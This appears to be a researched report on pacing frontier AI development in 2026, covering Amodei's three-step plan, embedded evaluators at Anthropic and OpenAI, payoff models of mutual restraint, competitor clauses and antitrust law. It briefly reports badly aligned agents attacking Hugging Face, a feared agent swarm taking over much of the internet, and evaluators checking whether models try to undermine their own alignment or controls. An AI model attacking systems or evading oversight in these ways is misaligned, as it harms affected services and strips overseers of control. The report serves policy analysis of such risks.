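Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which requires companies and governments to coordinate in a way that others can verify. Everything the two companies did over the summer was pacing within a company.

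### The letter and Amodei's three steps

The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for the second kind. Axios says all the frontier companies signed it together. Anthropic says more cautiously that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed. An employee's signature does not commit the employer.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

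He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
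- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time.

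Amodei's extra year is 26 times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause and longer than the roughly six months that Scher and colleagues thought the United States could pause alone. If they are still roughly right, the extra year depends on his third step, the one he controls least. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers China too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down, in which case the first two steps might be enough. Amodei evidently wants to protect the lead either way, since he also argues for restricting exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and for stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

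### Support from rivals, refusal from governments

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expressed support, Alberto writes. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

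Musk's version would leave out most of what worried Amodei. A company can use a model to build the next one without releasing it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. It adds that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a possible stock market listing and that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand its infrastructure.

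President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto quotes the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Later in September the two governments nevertheless agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and to keep talking, with another exchange due by November. A hotline could help after an accident like the one at Hugging Face, since the victim may be in the other country, but it does not limit what either side may train.

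| Offer | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | A signed text that binds no company |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | METR team in place since October |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Agreements with four organisations since 16 November, on narrower terms |
| Industry limits on the pace of progress | No agreed limit |
| US-China dialogue | A hotline announced and a date for one exchange; unclear whether it took place |

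### What the evaluators can see

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work inside the company. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can criticise publicly without revealing the redacted content. The other evaluators have less access and independence. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one part of a Risk Report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

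On 5 November METR published its first assessment under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to withhold it, especially for a company that wants the field to slow down, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment where they might have hoped to check it.

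OpenAI's terms are tighter. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, until about mid-March 2027, with access limited to agreed topics. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. If an employee not on an approved list contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under.

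In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

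Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, which requires less, and did not mention the pledge. His reading seems right as of December, since most people would not describe a four-month visit with a list of approved contacts as an employee's access. But Altman set no date for providing that access, so OpenAI can still say this is only the first phase.

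METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two companies ever agreed to stop a certain kind of training, METR could tell each that the other had stopped without passing on any secrets. To do that, it would need continuous access to both companies' records of computing use and the right to report a breach quickly. The assessments announced so far have other purposes.

### From weeks to a year

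The summer pauses were in each company's own interest. Neither could safely keep running agents in systems that had just failed, and another attack could have brought lawsuits and new laws. California did sue OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reported. A company also loses little of its lead by stopping for a few weeks, particularly when its closest rival is interrupted at about the same time.

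Nothing that happened in 2026 suggests either company would hold back for a year while rivals continue. A company that did so would finish its repairs long before the year ended, and it would be losing customers and perhaps investors to competitors. Under its current policy, Anthropic no longer promises a delay if a close competitor has weak safeguards.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also keeps it at the front of the race, which pushes other companies to go faster.

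Amodei now wants legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic aims to have a policy on pace by 15 January 2027. A law could bind rivals that would never match a voluntary pause, at least within one country.

A speed limit also needs a way to measure speed, which may be the hardest part to write. Anthropic has changed its definition of dangerously fast progress twice since February. Even with METR's staff inside the company, both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained quite uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence on how much AI was speeding up the work.

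## How commitments allow for what other firms and governments do

A developer that holds back alone may lose ground to those that don't. The commitments made or proposed since 2023 deal with this risk in very different ways, and several ignore it.

| Commitment | What somebody had to measure | Date | Outcome by early December 2026 | Who could enforce it | What it assumed about others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
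| OpenAI's safety compute | Share of the compute secured by July 2023 | July 2027 | Team dissolved; no figures published | Nobody outside OpenAI | Nothing |
| OpenAI's automated research | Tasks that AI agents complete | September 2026, March 2028 | First target met, according to OpenAI | Nobody outside OpenAI | Nothing |
| Anthropic's safety policy and roadmap | Capabilities, then finished projects | Various, up to July 2027 | General promise to pause withdrawn; goals due so far met, some only partly | Anthropic's board and trustees | Stronger safeguards depend on competitors |
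| Seoul pledge | Whether a framework existed | 10 February 2025 | Nine of the first 16 on time or within weeks | Nobody | All signatories would publish |
| Biden's reporting order | 10^26 operations in training | 28 January 2024 | Revoked in January 2025 | Commerce Department | Nothing |
| Caps on chip exports | Computing power sent to each country | 15 May 2025 | Never enforced | Commerce Department | Buyers would not switch to Chinese chips |
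| Trump's order on state AI laws | Whether agencies had acted | 11 March 2026 | All three deadlines missed | The president | Foreign rivals would gain from strict state rules |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 10^25 operations for the strictest duties | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Dates kept | European Commission | Every company selling in the EU must comply |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 operations, plus revenue for most duties | January 2026 to January 2028 | In force in California; a first breach alleged | Attorneys general | Other states would have similar rules |
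| White House accord | Whether teams, auditors and standards exist | 31 December 2026, 31 January 2027 | Pending | Nobody | Six rivals would act by the same dates |
| Pause letter | Power of new models compared with GPT-4 | Six months from March 2023 | No leading developer announced a pause | Nobody | Every developer would stop |
| Red lines campaign | Whether governments had an agreement | 31 December 2026 | No agreement | Nobody | Enough governments would join |
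| Training pauses of 2026 | Mostly, whether safeguards were ready | Mostly no fixed end | Most of the summer's paused work resumed | The company itself | Nothing |

Of these policies, only Anthropic's changes the company's duties according to what its rivals do. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks also contain clauses about competitors.

### A model with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose between holding back a model until its safeguards are ready and proceeding without them. The illustrative numbers below combine profit and safety as each developer values them.

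| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 8 for each | 1 for A, 9 for B |
| A proceeds | 9 for A, 1 for B | 3 for each |

If A promises to hold back whatever B does, B gets 8 by holding back too and 9 by proceeding, so B proceeds. Without the promise, both would have proceeded. A's unconditional promise therefore doesn't change what B does, but it lowers A's result from 3 to 1 and raises B's from 3 to 9.

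These numbers illustrate a collective action problem. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a paper by Amanda Askell and others that describes competition over AI safety as one.

Now suppose A promises to hold back only as long as B does. If B proceeds, A notices and responds in time with probability p, which leaves B with 3. Otherwise B gets 9. On average, B gets 3p + 9(1 - p), or 9 - 6p. This is less than the 8 B gets from holding back when p is above 1/6, so a 17% chance of detection and response is enough to make holding back B's better choice.

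B has reason to believe the threat, because once B has proceeded, A does better by proceeding too (3 instead of 1). But B has to make a similar promise, or A will be tempted to proceed and get 9.

The requirement of 1/6 is sensitive to the payoffs:

| Situation | B holds back if | Chance of detection and response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 9 - 6p is less than 8 | Above 17% |
| A responds late, so B still gets 6 when caught | 9 - 3p is less than 8 | Above 33% |
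| A wrongly accuses B one time in ten and proceeds | 9 - 6p is less than 7.3 | Above 28% |
| Getting ahead alone is worth 20 | 20 - 17p is less than 8 | Above 71% |

False accusations make holding back less rewarding. If B holds back but A wrongly concludes that it has not, B gets 1 instead of 8. A 10% chance of this lowers B's average payoff from holding back to 7.3.

The potential gain from proceeding alone matters most here. Some developers expect AI to automate much of AI research soon. If they also believe that the first company to achieve this will keep its lead, proceeding alone becomes far more attractive. Verification good enough for ordinary commercial competition might then be too weak.

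### When trust is enough

Suppose instead that proceeding alone is worth only 6 and the other payoffs stay the same. The payoff might be lower because an accident with an unsafe model would hurt the developer that built it, or bring lawsuits that wiped out much of its gain.

Holding back together is now the best outcome for both. If A holds back, B gets 8 by holding back too and 6 by proceeding, so it has no reason to cheat. But B will still proceed if it expects A to, because 3 is better than 1. Both developers could therefore end up racing even though each would prefer that both held back.

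A and B need assurance about each other's plans. If B thinks A will hold back with probability r, B's average payoff is 8r + (1 - r) from holding back and 6r + 3(1 - r) from proceeding, so holding back is better when r is above one half. With the original payoffs, assurance would not have been enough, because B would have proceeded even if it had been certain that A would hold back.

The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to be sure that all of them will hold back. Suppose any one company going ahead would spoil the result for the others, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back. The chance that they all hold back is 59% with five rivals and 48% with seven.

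It is hard to tell from companies' statements which set of payoffs is more accurate. Felstead quotes an Anthropic essay in which the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". A company that preferred mutual restraint might write this, but so might one that hoped to persuade its rivals to stop. Anthropic's insistence on verification suggests it does not think trust would be enough.

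### A known end date

Suppose A and B choose again every three months and know that their agreement ends after a year. In the last quarter, each is tempted to proceed because the other has no later quarter in which to respond. Both can foresee this, so holding back in the third quarter no longer earns cooperation in the fourth, and they are tempted to proceed in the third quarter too. The same reasoning applies to the second quarter and the first, so the agreement can unravel before it begins.

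Cooperation can survive if nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose each developer holds back until the other cheats, then proceeds in every later round, and that each round is followed by another with probability d. Holding back throughout is worth 8 / (1 - d), while cheating at once is worth 9 + 3d / (1 - d), so holding back is better when d is above 1/6. The chance of being caught has to meet the same threshold, because it plays the same role as the chance of another round.

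Real companies may not reason all the way back from the last round. Still, a pause that ends when an independent judge finds the safeguards ready is probably more stable than one that ends on a fixed day. Companies can also prepare for a fixed day. During a six-month pause, for example, a developer could collect chips and improve its algorithms so that it could start a huge training run as soon as the pause ended.

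A start date for restrictions creates a similar incentive to stockpile or rush beforehand, as the chip export caps and the EU's cut-off for older models did. It is unclear whether buyers or developers acted on that incentive, because chip sales and model releases were already increasing. Leading developers have not tried a mutual pause with a fixed end, so it is not known whether one would unravel.

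Some developers might treat the automation of AI research as the last round of competition, whatever an agreement says. A company that thinks it will soon be too far ahead for anyone to respond has little to gain from future cooperation. This is a reason to agree on limits well before developers think they are close to automating AI research.

### Four designs

| Design | When it applies | Main weakness | Example |
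|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | At once | Rivals can proceed while the promiser waits | OpenAI holding back a model |
| Conditional on rivals | While rivals also hold back | Somebody has to check, and one reckless rival can end it | Anthropic's offer to pause |
| In force once enough join | After a set number or share has signed | Outsiders benefit without joining, or can block it | Montreal Protocol on ozone |
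| Imposed by law | From the date in the law | It stops at the border, and lawmakers can change it | EU AI Act |

Unilateral restraint is the easiest kind of restraint to start. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Such a delay makes sense if it is short, if the company has a comfortable lead, or if releasing an unsafe product would harm the company itself. Longer delays are harder to sustain.

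A conditional promise protects a company better than an unconditional one, but if company A will hold back only once company B does, and B only once A does, both can wait forever. They can avoid this by agreeing to start on the same day, but that agreement raises a competition law problem.

An agreement that takes effect only after enough parties join removes the risk of going first. Suppose there are five developers. When one holds back, it loses 5, but the added safety is worth 3 to every developer, including itself. A developer that holds back alone therefore has a net loss of 2. If all five hold back, each has a net gain of 10.

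| Number needed for the agreement to start | Gain for each member if exactly that many join | Gain for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | No outsiders |

Suppose an agreement takes effect only if at least three of five parties join. If two have signed, the third gains 4 by joining, because the agreement doesn't take effect otherwise. A fourth then gets 9 by staying out and only 7 by joining, so only three join, although all five would gain more if everyone did. Requiring all five to join solves this problem but gives each of them a veto.

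The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had a rule of this kind. It could take effect only after enough countries had ratified it and together accounted for most of the world's use of the chemicals. Without the second condition, many small users could have brought the treaty into force without the large ones. An AI treaty could similarly require that the countries ratifying it together have most of the world's computing power available for training.

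A law changes the payoffs directly. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. With the original numbers, an expected penalty above 1 point makes holding back better if the rival also holds back, and one above 2 points makes it better whatever the rival does. If a point were worth $100 million, the second threshold would be $200 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far below that, and its law requires developers to hold models back only where their own frameworks do. The European maximum for a developer with a turnover of €30 billion is €900 million, which could be enough if the chance of paying it were about one in four.

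Governments can also use the first three designs among themselves, but there is no world legislature to impose the fourth on them. A national law therefore solves the problem between companies in one country but not between countries.

### The competitor clauses of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The competitor clause covers the case where another developer builds or releases a model at one of these levels without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust its own safeguards for that kind of capability, on three conditions:

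- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

The full text of the clause is much stricter than OpenAI's summary in its announcement, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line stating that the company "may adjust our requirements". Under the full text, two companies with this clause cannot keep lowering their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a rival's rate 6. OpenAI could go down to 7, but a rival with the same clause could not respond by going below 6, because its safeguards would already be weaker than OpenAI's.

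A third company without the clause can still lead both of them to weaken their safeguards. If a developer published the weights of a High model with no safeguards, almost anything OpenAI did would be more protective. Only the first condition would then limit OpenAI much, and it would be easy to satisfy because the overall risk would already be high. Small increases can also add up, as Stelling and colleagues warned. Ten successive 4% increases would raise the total risk by 48%.

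OpenAI also judges whether all three conditions are met, although the public acknowledgement would at least let outsiders dispute its judgement. Under a less noticeable passage, rivals' behaviour can affect ordinary release decisions without OpenAI having to invoke the clause or acknowledge this publicly. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning what competitors have already released and how well they protect it.

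The framework also requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra under this rule in August 2026. It had never before paused any development for safety reasons, according to Fortune. The clause on rivals could have helped OpenAI avoid the slowdown only if OpenAI had confirmed that a rival had a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection.

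In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August the company was rewriting it, so the clause may change.

Google DeepMind's clause was broader than OpenAI's. The Carnegie Endowment paper on if-then commitments describes Google's 2024 framework, under which Google planned to pause deployment or development, or add further protocols, if a model reached a danger threshold before its safeguards were ready. In February 2025 Google added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause allows exceptions to a full set of safeguards, whereas Google's wording left it uncertain whether the safeguards would apply at all.

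Another OpenAI clause about competitors works in the opposite direction. Its charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But the charter does not define which projects qualify or how close they must be, so OpenAI could easily argue that a particular rival does not qualify.

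### Whether the clauses help

The main argument for such clauses is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its place, the danger remains and the careful developer has less influence over it. In the essay Felstead discusses, Anthropic wrote that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it wanted. A company bound by a strict promise can also be tempted to understate what its models can do. Anthropic said this of its old policy, although Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not think it had led to unreasonable decisions.

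A company also might not keep an unconditional promise. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that developers would discard their policies when these became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate large losses. If they are right, a promise that openly states an exception is more useful than one that seems absolute but is later dropped.

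But this argument applies to fewer cases than companies sometimes suggest. It does not apply to interruptions as short as the pauses of 2026. Many safeguards, such as better security or staff to monitor models, cost money but don't delay a release by much. A pause can also achieve something even if rivals continue. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic could have pushed others to address the collective action problem.

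The case against the clauses is that almost every company can find a competitor with weaker safeguards. If each uses another's safeguards to justify weakening its own, standards fall even though none wanted this. Gallagher expects rules that companies write for themselves to converge on the weakest. A clause may also reduce pressure on the worst developer, since its rivals can relax their own standards instead of publicly demanding that it improve.

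Companies can meet part of this objection through careful drafting. OpenAI's floor and its duty to announce a change are real limits, and a company could go further by requiring an outside evaluator to confirm the facts about the rival. It could also make every adjustment expire after three months unless it showed that the rival's safeguards were still weak. Some clauses call for stronger safeguards, like Anthropic's promise to try to match better ones that cost about the same. The hope in the Carnegie Endowment paper was for a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safeguards because they cannot release powerful models without them. That depends on a firm requirement, and a broad competitor clause weakens it.

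A narrow exception seems better than either a blanket one or a promise the company will probably abandon. It should cover only delays and safeguards that would make the company lose its competitive position, and all other commitments should be unconditional.

### How competition law limits agreements

Companies can't simply agree to hold back together. The main American antitrust law, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. Some kinds are illegal "per se", meaning a court will not consider the reasons for them. Agreements to restrict output are a standard example, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

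How much legal risk a scheme carries depends on its design. Felstead discusses one by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models until the problem is dealt with.

| Version of the scheme | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
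| Each company has its own contract with a shared auditor, which triggers pauses | More defensible than a formal agreement, but still works like joint restraint |
| The companies formally agree to pause | High, because a court might consider it illegal per se |

He points out that the features that make a pause work (commitment, notification, verification and penalties for cheating) also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. In the two-developer model, developer A needs a good chance of detecting cheating, and building a detection system creates that legal risk. If lawsuits reduced the value of mutual restraint from 8 to 7, the chance of detection A needs would double from 1/6 to 1/3.

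A safety justification may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. However, *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* notes that some Supreme Court opinions have been more lenient towards self-regulation by professions. Felstead thinks a court might also treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who are not customers. But he expects the prospect of years of litigation and damages of up to three times the harm to deter companies even if they might win.

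The first such case was filed on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. The evidence she describes is public: the essay, the approving replies from the other companies' leaders on the same day, and the July letter about pressure not to slow down alone.

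The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They will have to show that the replies amounted to an agreement. This may be difficult because Altman and Musk endorsed different parts of the plan and no company accepted a specific limit.

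European law can apply to similar conduct, since regulators look at agreements on technical development as well as on prices. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, notes that the EU fined carmakers that had agreed not to do better than emissions rules required. The comparison isn't exact, because those companies were withholding a public benefit, while AI developers would be delaying products to reduce a public danger.

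Legal uncertainty also affects cooperation that involves no restrictions. Just Security describes researchers who find a weakness that other companies' models may share, but a long legal review discourages them from contacting those companies. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already on the market. Felstead suspects that they may have limited the tests this way because they feared regulators.

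The US government could reduce the uncertainty by issuing new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the old ones in December 2024 and asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan before carrying it out. An existing law gives joint research ventures some protection, but it excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover a pause.

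Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Altman argued companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting safety work. They don't need to wait for one to use embedded evaluators, which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says require no coordination between competitors. The firm also thinks a court would treat companies more favorably if they researched safety together but set their own development timelines. A shared limit on training compute would be much harder to defend.

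Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If the law required developers to stop at a given capability, they would not need to agree with one another, and obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Without such a law, each company could have an outside evaluator publish whether it is holding back, and decide for itself how to respond to the others. This would provide some of the assurance in the model, but the September lawsuit shows that plaintiffs may treat even public statements as evidence of a deal.
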